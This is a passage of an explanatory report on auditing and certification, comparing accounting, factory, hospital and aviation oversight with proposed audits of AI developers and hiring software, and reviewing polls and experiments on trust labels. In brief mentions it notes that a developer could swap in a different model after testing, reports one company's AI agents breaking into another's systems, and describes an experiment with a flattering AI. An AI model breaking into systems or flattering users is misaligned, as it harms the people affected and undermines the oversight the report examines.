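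Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator was willing to cut off a plant's electricity. An AI developer that faces a small fine, or none, has less reason to change anything after an unfavourable report.

### After Enron

Accountants have long faced this conflict. The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had approved its accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so Andersen risked losing both fees if it upset Enron's managers.

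Staff at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, destroyed Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. It stopped auditing public companies that year, so when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, it was too late to save the business. Andersen's collapse reduced the number of giant accounting firms from five to four, now called the Big Four. With so few left, a regulator would hesitate to close another. Regulators could easily face the same problem in AI auditing if only two or three firms can examine a frontier developer.

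Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It restricted the other services that auditors can sell to companies they audit, and made a committee of the company's directors, instead of its executives, responsible for hiring the auditor. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, wanted to make companies change audit firms regularly. Congress didn't adopt the idea, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

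The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them. Every year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and examine the evidence behind them. Their most important finding is a "Part I.A deficiency", meaning that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The accounts may still have been correct, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte.

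The following table gives the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency at the six largest firms, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young (EY) | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
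| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 46% of audits in 2023 and 39% in 2024. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports faults in 66% of the brokerage audits inspected in 2025. These figures overstate how common bad audits are, because inspectors mostly pick audits that look risky. But inspectors keep finding opinions without enough evidence behind them, even though accountants have exams, licences and generations of agreed standards. So anyone inspecting AI audits today should expect to find at least as many deficiencies.

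The Big Four's combined deficiency rate in PCAOB inspections fell from 20% to 8% in one year. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the firms' audits improved that much. He estimates the odds of such a large fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000.

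Kramer suspects that the board has become more lenient, though he concedes that he is speculating. The SEC, which oversees the board, had replaced all but one of its members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. Firms can challenge a draft report in private before the public sees it, and the board dated EY's report two months later than Deloitte's and KPMG's. The board's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY. Enforcement has weakened too, though this could have several causes. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reported that disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and that penalties halved.

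The better results could also have innocent explanations. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Big Four's combined rate was also low in 2020, at 12%, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Kramer's odds rule out luck, but they don't rule out the possibility that inspectors picked less risky audits in 2025, which would have lowered the rate without any change in the auditors or any political pressure.

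Outsiders can't settle the question, because the law keeps draft findings and firms' objections confidential. Investors can't inspect audits themselves, so they rely on the PCAOB without being able to tell whether they should. A similar body for AI auditors could reduce this problem by publishing how it chooses which audits to inspect, how many draft findings it drops, and why.

### Who is qualified to audit AI?

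AI auditing has no equivalent of the accountant's licence. The White House Accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators, but Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help a developer design its safety controls and then report favourably on them. Avani Desai heads Schellman, which sells such audits and would probably gain from rules that excluded less established rivals, but she is right that these definitions are missing. She proposes measures including minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of auditors' work, but none of these would change who pays the auditors.

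The UK government is frank in its 2025 roadmap about the drawbacks of its three models for improving AI assurance.

| Model | What it vouches for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual's skills and conduct | Depends on training and qualifications that are still patchy |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Can be slow and costly, and may fix a method in place before experts agree on it |
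| Accreditation | A firm's competence and impartiality | Accreditors have few AI standards to judge firms against |

Starting with individuals met a need. Research for the government by the Alan Turing Institute found that firms mostly train AI auditors themselves, and that aspiring auditors have no clear route into the work. The other two models would also have had fewer agreed standards to rely on. Certifying a method for bias audits, for example, gives buyers little assurance if specialists still dispute how to measure bias.

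Progress has been slow. In June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, the government launched the consortium that is supposed to build the profession. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it, and Computer Weekly reports that the technologist Emma McGuigan chairs it. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the consortium has a year to produce the promised code of ethics and skills framework. It will also work out what information assessors need from developers. The code will be voluntary and can't stop anyone from selling audits, so a register that can expel members would have to come later.

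Groves and colleagues, from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance, evaluation, standards or training. Most agreed that the work requires technical, legal and risk-management knowledge, and that one person is unlikely to be expert in all three. A team auditing the triage tool might need a statistician, a specialist in medical-device law and an emergency nurse. A certificate held by one of them would be little evidence of the others' competence.

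Auditors' skills can also become outdated quickly. One interviewee described the methods for evaluating AI agents as "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. Groves and colleagues therefore recommend certificates with separate tracks for different specialisms. They warn that an auditor with a general certificate might feel qualified to assess a bank's AI and wrongly call it safe.

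Experienced auditors may see no reason to apply for a certificate. If most applicants were beginners, buyers might come to see the certificate as a sign of inexperience. A similar selection problem affected website seals. Many interviewees also thought their own organisation was the best one to certify auditors. That is a reason to give the decision to a body with no financial stake in it, and interviewees generally wanted governments or national accreditation bodies involved.

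### Making auditors answerable

A qualified auditor still needs a reason to report bad news. One option is to let people who relied on a false pass sue the auditor. Suppose passing a dangerous tool earns the auditor £60,000, and one false pass in 50 leads to a successful claim for £5 million. The expected cost of a false pass is then £100,000, so an auditor interested only in money would refuse to give one. But if the auditor has only £1 million and no insurance, it can't lose more than that, so the expected cost drops to £20,000 and the auditor can expect to profit from a false pass.

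Liability works only if auditors have enough money or insurance to cover the harm. Insurers would then have a reason to ask how carefully an audit firm works. But large damages awards could make auditors too cautious to reach clear conclusions, or lead good small firms to leave the market.

An auditor who hopes for a job at the developer may hesitate to offend its managers, even if a central pool pays the audit fee. Cooling-off periods are meant to reduce this temptation. Under US law, if a company hires a member of its audit team as a top finance executive, the audit firm can't audit that company for a year. California considered a similar wait for AI auditors before settling on a weaker rule. A strict rule would be a greater burden in AI than in accounting, because few people understand frontier models and many of them move between developers, research groups and government. A regulator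 could ease that burden by applying the wait only to the company the person had audited.

Pooled funding removes the fee as a reason for leniency. Developers would pay a levy to a regulator or independent fund, which would then choose the auditors. The PCAOB runs on a levy that falls mostly on public companies, but the money pays for inspecting auditors, and each company still picks its own auditor. Public funding would work similarly, but taxpayers would bear the cost and the auditors' budget would depend on politicians.

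Neither kind of funding helps an auditor who depends on the developer's goodwill for access, as METR did for its inquiry with Redwood at OpenAI. To be fully independent, an auditor needs both a legal right of access and funding from someone other than the developer.

Someone would also have to inspect the auditors' work, as the PCAOB does for accountants. Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted regulators to act against auditors who break professional norms. To do that well, a regulator would need to examine working papers and repeat some tests, because developers would mostly complain about auditors who were too strict.

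### Does the profession have to come first?

Industry associations opposed California's auditor register, arguing in part that AI auditing was too immature to regulate, and they had a point. Only about 80 of the UK's roughly 500 AI assurance companies specialise in the work, according to figures that Groves and colleagues cite. A law that required thousands of audits next year would produce many poor ones.

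The reply is that few people will train for a profession with no customers. An interviewee in *Going pro?* who works in AI auditing proposed announcing compulsory annual audits for 2027, which would "give us a couple of years to build up the ecosystem". Auditors would profit from such a law, but developers would also start fixing problems earlier if they knew an auditor was coming. Customers can create some demand without a law. A consultant told Groves and colleagues about a supplier that got certified at the consultancy's request and then won business from its competitors. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* still lists what creates real demand for outside assurance as an open question.

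Gujarat is a useful test of the demand-first argument. The court made audits compulsory before India had any such system, and an industry did appear, with 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment. But most plants wanted a cheap report with the right numbers, and the firms largely sold them that for 13 years, until someone began repeating the measurements. New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring software have a related weakness. Some of Groves and colleagues' interviewees complained that the law requires auditors to compare how often the software favours different groups, but not to check whether it picks good candidates.

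A legal requirement can therefore create an audit industry quickly, but the industry will supply whatever the law checks for. The United States made audits of listed companies compulsory in the 1930s but didn't set up a body to inspect those audits until 2002. AI regulators could introduce audits and inspections together, while there are still few audits to inspect. If only half a dozen developers need an Illinois audit in 2028, a second team could repeat part of each audit.

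## Do audits and certificates change what organisations do?

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI, under Local Law 144. Researchers and state officials have since studied how employers responded and found little sign that the audits changed hiring. Some of the evidence from older certificates, for factories and hospitals, is more encouraging.

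### New York's audits of hiring software

The law applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Under the city's rules, reproduced by American Legal Publishing, the auditor can't have helped develop or use the tool and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

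The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. (If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.) Suppose 330 people apply for a job and the software decides who gets an interview:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
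|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 50 | 23 | 46% | 0.92 |
| Black | 80 | 34 | 42.5% | 0.85 |

American regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. This tool meets that threshold. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.5 could publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other laws against discrimination would still apply. The idea was that publicity and the threat of federal action would push employers towards fairer software, and that job seekers could avoid companies with bad results.

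Job seekers can use audits only if they can find them. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (5%) had published an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so rates may differ for warehouse or restaurant jobs. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

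### Why a missing audit proves little

The study doesn't show that 95% of these employers broke the law. The students might have found no audit because an employer didn't use such a tool, had decided that its tool was exempt, hadn't heard of the law, or was still looking for an auditor. The employer might also have had an audit that it decided not to publish, or have published one where the students didn't look.

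That last possibility is hard to check because the city's definition depends on how an employer uses a tool. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two banks buy the same software for scoring CVs. The first interviews whoever scores highest, while the second gives the score the same weight as a recruiter's opinion. Only the first bank needs an audit, but an applicant can't see how either bank uses the score. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

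Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Outsiders also can't tell whether bias is rising or falling, because they see results only from employers that chose to publish.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024), thought that many and perhaps most tools on the market fell below that threshold, and several said that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. An employer with a bad ratio could be safer breaking Local Law 144 than publishing a result that a plaintiff could use in a discrimination lawsuit. The largest fine for one violation is $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, and a lawsuit can cost much more.

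### What the published audits leave out

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger collection of 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is less favourable than the earlier study's result, but the two conflict less than they seem to, because the reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each, so even a small share of low ratios could affect many audits.

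Missing information is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose that, in the example above, the software also rejected 20 Black applicants who had left the race question blank. The true selection rate for Black applicants would be 34 out of 100, and the impact ratio would be 0.68 instead of 0.85. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all the applicants with missing data belonged to whichever group they were examining, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, 28% could have been.

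Some audits used no data from real applicants. The rules allow "test data" when there is too little real data, and one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Like the pollution auditors in Gujarat who invented their readings, that auditor did not measure actual results. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023.

The rules also let auditors pool data from several jobs and employers. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants apply for each of two jobs. The tool selects 60 white and 40 Black applicants for the first job, an impact ratio of 0.67, and 50 white and 60 Black applicants for the second. When the data are pooled, the selection rates are 55% and 50%, and the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.91. Someone rejected for the first job would not see that job's disparity in the audit.

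*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, had screened for 156 employers. The pooled ratio for Black applicants was 0.90. But under American guidelines discrimination is assessed job by job, and on that basis 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. A pooled audit can therefore miss a lot of adverse impact, even when the vendor tries to remove bias from every model it builds, as pymetrics did. The data end in 2022, before the law took effect, so they don't show whether the law worked.

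### Enforcement by telephone

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was responsible for enforcing the law and relied mainly on complaints. The department's head at the time told the city council that her staff were not experts in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work (Mayuga, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She said the department had received few complaints and was taking an "education-first approach".

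In December 2025, the New York state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement of Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), his staff called the city's hotline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some concerning the independence of the companies' auditors.

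The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is weak reassurance, because it had mostly waited for complaints, the hotline was losing them, and few applicants know that software rejected them. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to look into why complaints were so rare or to set up ways of finding violations that nobody had complained about. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

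The department may become more active. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff and an early interest in decisions made by algorithms.

One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using AI hiring tools for New York jobs, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that others had done the same. Whether applicants are better off depends on how fair whatever replaces the tools is, and the law doesn't require bias audits of human recruiters.

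### Older certificates and the firms that choose them

Researchers have studied companies' ISO management-system certificates for decades. Certified firms often do better than others, but this could be because careful firms are more likely to get certified. Suppose 50 careful factories have two accidents a year each and 50 careless ones have six, and certification changes neither number. If 40 careful factories and ten careless ones get certified, certified factories will average 2.8 accidents and uncertified ones 5.2, so certification will appear to cut accidents by nearly half.

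To reduce this problem, researchers compare each adopter with a similar firm that didn't adopt. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, did this for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Adopters were much more likely to stay in business. Among the survivors, sales and employment grew roughly a tenth more at adopters than at the matched firms. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries didn't.

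These benefits go mostly to the company and its staff. If customers demand ISO 9001, a certified firm could also grow because it can bid for more contracts, even if its products are no better. Matching can't remove every difference between firms. If a company's ambitious new manager seeks certification and wins new customers in the same year, the standard will appear to have brought in those customers.

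Toffel's *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* (2006) found that ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, attracted companies that already had better environmental records, and that adopters then improved more than similar companies that hadn't adopted it. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that ISO 14001 improved compliance with environmental regulations. Both findings suggest that a management standard can change conduct even though it sets no limit on pollution. However, those companies also faced environmental laws with real penalties, and few comparable laws apply to AI developers.

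Hospital accreditation has produced weaker results. Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018) compared American hospitals accredited by private bodies with those inspected by state agencies, using records of more than 4 million older patients. Within 30 days, 10.2% of medical patients at accredited hospitals had died, against 10.6% at the others, a difference the researchers did not treat as statistically significant. Death rates after surgery were the same, at 2.4%. Slightly fewer medical patients were readmitted at accredited hospitals, 22.4% against 23.2%. Since every hospital had some outside inspection, the study can't show what would happen without any.

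A trial in South Africa avoided the selection problem by randomly assigning half of 20 public hospitals in KwaZulu-Natal to an accreditation programme (Salmon, Heavens and colleagues, 2003). Compliance with the accreditor's standards rose from 38% to 76% in those hospitals and from 37% to 38% in the others. But only one of eight indicators of quality, nurses' opinions of the care, clearly improved, so the programme looked much more successful on compliance than on quality. The trial was small and may have ended too early to detect benefits to patients.

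Accreditors' inspections can affect patients, at least while the inspectors are on site. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied 1,984 unannounced inspections of American hospitals, comparing patients admitted during the inspection week with those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. Deaths within 30 days were 7.03% in inspection weeks and 7.21% in the others. After adjustments, the gap was about 12 deaths per 10,000 patients. Because the study compared each hospital with itself, the gap can't be explained by better hospitals being more likely to seek accreditation. The most likely explanation is that staff take more care when they know inspectors are watching, and less after the inspectors leave.

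### Breast implants, a garment factory and an airliner

Effects on average can hide the rare case in which a certifier misses something terrible.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. To put the CE mark on them, it needed approval from a notified body and used TÜV Rheinland of Germany. TÜV assessed the company's quality system and the design documents, which specified medical-grade silicone. TÜV did not notice that PIP was filling many of the implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone.

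TÜV visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, so PIP's staff had time to hide the industrial silicone and the records that mentioned it. TÜV didn't test finished implants or look at PIP's business records, which could have shown that the company was buying far too little medical silicone for the implants it sold. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on evidence of a fault. EU law now requires surprise audits of such manufacturers at least once every five years.

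An AI developer could similarly deceive an auditor by submitting one model for testing and giving customers a cheaper one, and swapping models takes less effort than hiding drums of silicone.

In August 2012 the Italian certifier RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, under SA8000, a standard for working conditions, including child labour, working hours, and health and safety. About three weeks later, on 11 September, the factory burned down and more than 250 people died. Many could not get out because exits were locked and windows had bars. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire. No auditor could have predicted the arson, but an auditor should have seen that the workers had no way to escape.

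RINA had relied on a local contractor to carry out the audit, so the certificate carried the name of a well-known European firm but rested on the judgement of a company that the factory's foreign customers had probably never heard of. A manager can also easily hide locked doors from a visitor by unlocking them for the day. Workers would know, but they may not tell a stranger if they could lose their jobs for it. The customers wanted both low prices and a certificate, so the factory had more reason to pass an audit than to spend money on fire exits.

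In the third case, a government regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to do much of the checking. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful but did not fully update the safety analysis it had given the FAA. The officials who decided what pilots needed to know were unaware of the stronger version, and they approved a manual that didn't mention MCAS. In a 2016 company survey of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, 39% of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

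### Aviation as a model for AI

In June 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that "we should model AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration". According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he proposed that qualified third parties test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release.

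There are good reasons for the comparison with aviation. Commercial flying is very safe, and regulators can take an aircraft out of service, a power that New York's consumer department lacks over hiring software. They grounded the 737 MAX worldwide within days of the second crash, and American airlines could not fly passengers on it again for more than 20 months. Independent investigators also examine each crash and publish their findings, whether or not the manufacturer wants them to.

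The FAA let Boeing do much of the checking on the 737 MAX because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best. Governments would be under more pressure to do the same with AI, since so few outsiders understand frontier models. Brundage and colleagues say that letting companies check their own work has a "checkered track record" in many industries, and the 737 MAX is a serious example. Amodei's proposal avoids the worst of this by having outsiders run the tests. A framework that Anthropic published with his essay would also let evaluators see the unredacted risk report and say publicly whether they disagreed with it, which Boeing's employees were hardly in a position to do. However, the developer would still hire the evaluator.

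Changes after approval would be a greater problem for AI than for aviation, because a frontier model and its safeguards may change many times between formal tests. An aircraft design can stay in production for decades, and the manufacturer needs approval for significant changes. Even so, one important change to MCAS during development was enough to mislead the regulator.

### The checks that worked

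Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied workplace safety inspections that California's regulator had assigned at random within dangerous industries. Over the following years, inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injury claims and 26% lower injury costs than similar workplaces that the regulator had not picked. By contrast, ISO 9001 had reduced injuries in California only slightly and had no detectable effect on their cost.

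The comparison isn't entirely fair to ISO 9001, which is about quality, not safety. But the inspectors had several advantages over a certifier. They looked directly for hazards, the company hadn't chosen or paid them, and they could impose fines and order repairs. The new audit system in Gujarat, which also reduced pollution, had similar advantages.

New York's law lacks most of them. The employer decides whether it needs an audit and hires the auditor, and the law sets no penalty for a bad result. An honest employer that publishes its result may even risk a lawsuit it could have avoided by not publishing. The city could reduce that advantage by making every employer that uses hiring software file a short statement naming the tool and explaining any exemption it claims. Officials could then investigate a random sample, and a missing audit with no claimed exemption would suggest a violation.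 Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central public collection of audits, which would stop employers from quietly replacing or removing old ones.

Penalties alone wouldn't be enough, because a company that expects an inspection can prepare for it. PIP had a great deal to lose if TÜV caught it, so it hid the evidence. The stronger the punishment, the more an assessor needs surprise visits and records that the company can't easily rewrite, such as the invoices from PIP's suppliers. For an AI developer, these might be logs of computer use, or a copy of the product bought through an ordinary customer's account and compared with the version the auditor tested.

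The ISO 14001 studies suggest that management standards can still help a company that wants to improve. A hospital may benefit, for example, when a careful but disorganised triage supplier adopts one. If the supplier is hiding a fault, the hospital needs someone to carry out unannounced inspections.

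## Do certificates raise public confidence, and in the right cases?

The patients ranked by the triage tool will probably never read an audit report, though they may notice a badge on the hospital's website. Most people say in polls that they like the idea of outside checks, and in several experiments a label raised people's trust in AI. But a badge that raised trust in careless developers as well as careful ones would do harm, because the goal, in O'Neill's terms, is for people to trust the trustworthy.

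### What people tell pollsters

The University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) asked people whether they "would be more willing to trust an AI system" if each of eight safeguards was in place. On average, 83% agreed at least somewhat. Assurance by an independent third party had the least support, at 74%, compared with 86% for the right to opt out of data use, 84% for monitoring of accuracy and 82% for clear accountability when something goes wrong. According to IT-Online, the researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025.

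KPMG sells audits, so it gains if people want more of them. However, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) state in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* that the Melbourne team led the design, data collection and analysis. The question is a bigger problem, because every safeguard on the list sounds desirable and people could agree that one would help without giving anything up. In the same survey, 83% of people did not know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, so most were probably imagining these safeguards rather than judging any they had come across.

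Americans would rather have outsiders test AI than leave it to the developers. In a 2025 survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, 72% said that independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 48% chose the government and 37% chose each company. (People could evidently pick more than one.)

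Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports even stronger support. The polling company paid for its own survey of 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, and asked how strongly they supported or opposed several possible rules. It found that 89% supported requiring independent third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and the same share wanted companies to disclose their safety test results.

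The other 11% opposed independent review, so respondents apparently couldn't answer "not sure". Another question, on whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to decide if a model was safe, let them say they weren't familiar enough with the situation, and 56% did. The poll is therefore good evidence that few Americans object to outside review, but weaker evidence that most have thought about what it should involve.

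Trust in the companies is low. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, 27% of Americans said they trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. In a February poll with The Economist, YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans had little or no trust in AI itself.

None of these polls can show whether people are too suspicious or not suspicious enough. Some loss of trust may have been reasonable in a year when one company's agents broke into another company's systems.

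### What labels do in experiments

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 Swiss adults, chosen to match the census on age and sex. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss certificate with 35 criteria, and rated the same imaginary systems again as if each had earned the label.

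Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose from 53 to 61 for high-stakes uses and from 72 to 76 for low-stakes ones. The researchers report effect sizes of 0.27 to 0.51, which they call small to medium. The largest is the nine-point rise in trust divided by the standard deviation of people's changes. Divided by the standard deviation of their first ratings, which varied widely, the same rise is only about 0.3.

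Everyone rated the systems first without the label and then with it, so some may have guessed that the researchers expected higher ratings the second time. No comparison group rated the systems twice without a label. The Swiss Digital Initiative, the foundation behind the label, contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey but took no part in the analysis.

De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the problem of repeated ratings by randomly assigning people to see a label or not. In the largest of their three experiments, with 846 people in an online sample designed to represent the UK, the label raised belief in the AI's competence from 4.3 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale (about 0.7 standard deviations). Intention to use the AI rose from 3.4 to 4.0 (about 0.4 standard deviations).

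Part of that gap may be a penalty for lacking a label, because the researchers told the comparison group that the system had not received one. The effect also varied a lot between experiments. The same simple label on the same fictional hiring tool raised belief in the tool's competence by about one point in a sample of 128 people and by two points in a sample of 232. The researchers recruited both samples through social media and direct messages, and most participants lived in Germany.

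Scharowski and colleagues saw larger gains for high-stakes uses, while de Almeida and colleagues found no reliable difference between high and low stakes. People in the Swiss study trusted the high-stakes systems much less to begin with, which left more room for improvement. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, describes a similar idea called a "trust tipping point", in which a label raises trust in a system that people doubt but adds nothing once they trust it enough. It also cites studies in which labels had no effect.

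In a preregistered experiment, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (*In seal we trust?*, 2024) found that trust seals generally did not change people's trust in AI systems. Trust did increase among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

### Can people tell a strict certificate from an empty one?

Scharowski's and de Almeida's teams both used imaginary systems, so their labels could not be wrong. Their experiments can show that a label changes people's opinions, but not that the change is an improvement.

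In the earlier Bayes example, a pass from the strict certifier justified raising confidence in a developer from 60% to 82%, but a pass from the lenient one justified raising it only to 63%. A patient who raised their confidence by nine points for any badge, roughly as the Swiss participants did, would end up at 69% in both cases. That is too low for the developer with the strict certificate and too high for the one with the lenient certificate.

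De Almeida and colleagues came close to testing whether people respond to the substance behind a label. In their second experiment, some participants saw a plain label and others saw one that also listed seven principles for trustworthy AI. The longer label raised belief in the tool's competence by a further half a point. The list shows what the certifier was looking for, but it isn't evidence that the tool met those principles any better, because a careless certifier could print the same list.

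Graded labels might help people distinguish between systems. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with traffic-light labels. A better grade raised their trust in the product, their intention to use it and how much they thought it was worth. This shows that people can read a grade, but the participants had no way to judge whether the grader had done a good job.

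Pfeuffer also found that people rated products with no label about the same as those with a middling grade, so in a voluntary scheme, a developer that expected a bad grade would do better not to take part. But when De Almeida and colleagues pointed out the missing label, people who had seen a certified system rated an uncertified one lower for competence than people who had not (3.9 against 4.2). That penalty could encourage careless developers to join, but it would also hurt a careful start-up still waiting for its audit.

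A direct test would use two real triage tools, one good and one bad, and two certificates, one based on an outside team's tests and one on a questionnaire that the developer filled in. Researchers would randomly assign people to see a tool with one certificate or none, along with a short account of what the certifier did. If both certificates raised trust equally, people would be responding to the badge alone.

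Such a test should also measure what people do, because stated trust can be a poor guide to behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI that flattered its users. Telling people about the flattery or its effects lowered their moral trust in the AI by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. The experiment tested warnings rather than certificates, but a similar gap could affect the findings of Scharowski's and de Almeida's teams, which both relied on what people said they would do.

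Experience could correct misplaced trust. OwnYourAI, a website that summarises AI research for businesses, describes an experiment in which an unreliable AI system lost more trust if it was certified, because the certificate had raised expectations. But users have to notice the failures first, and the triage tool's patients often can't.

### Which certifiers do people believe?

People give different answers depending on the country, the question and the options on offer.

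| Question | Government | Independent body | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should award an AI label? Swiss adults (Scharowski and colleagues) | 49% | 37% (non-governmental organisations) | 5% |
| Who should test AI before release? Americans (Vigers and Lall) | 48% | 72% (independent experts) | 37% (each company) |
| Whom do you trust more to decide whether a model is safe? Americans (Verasight) | 30% | Not offered | 14% (Anthropic) |

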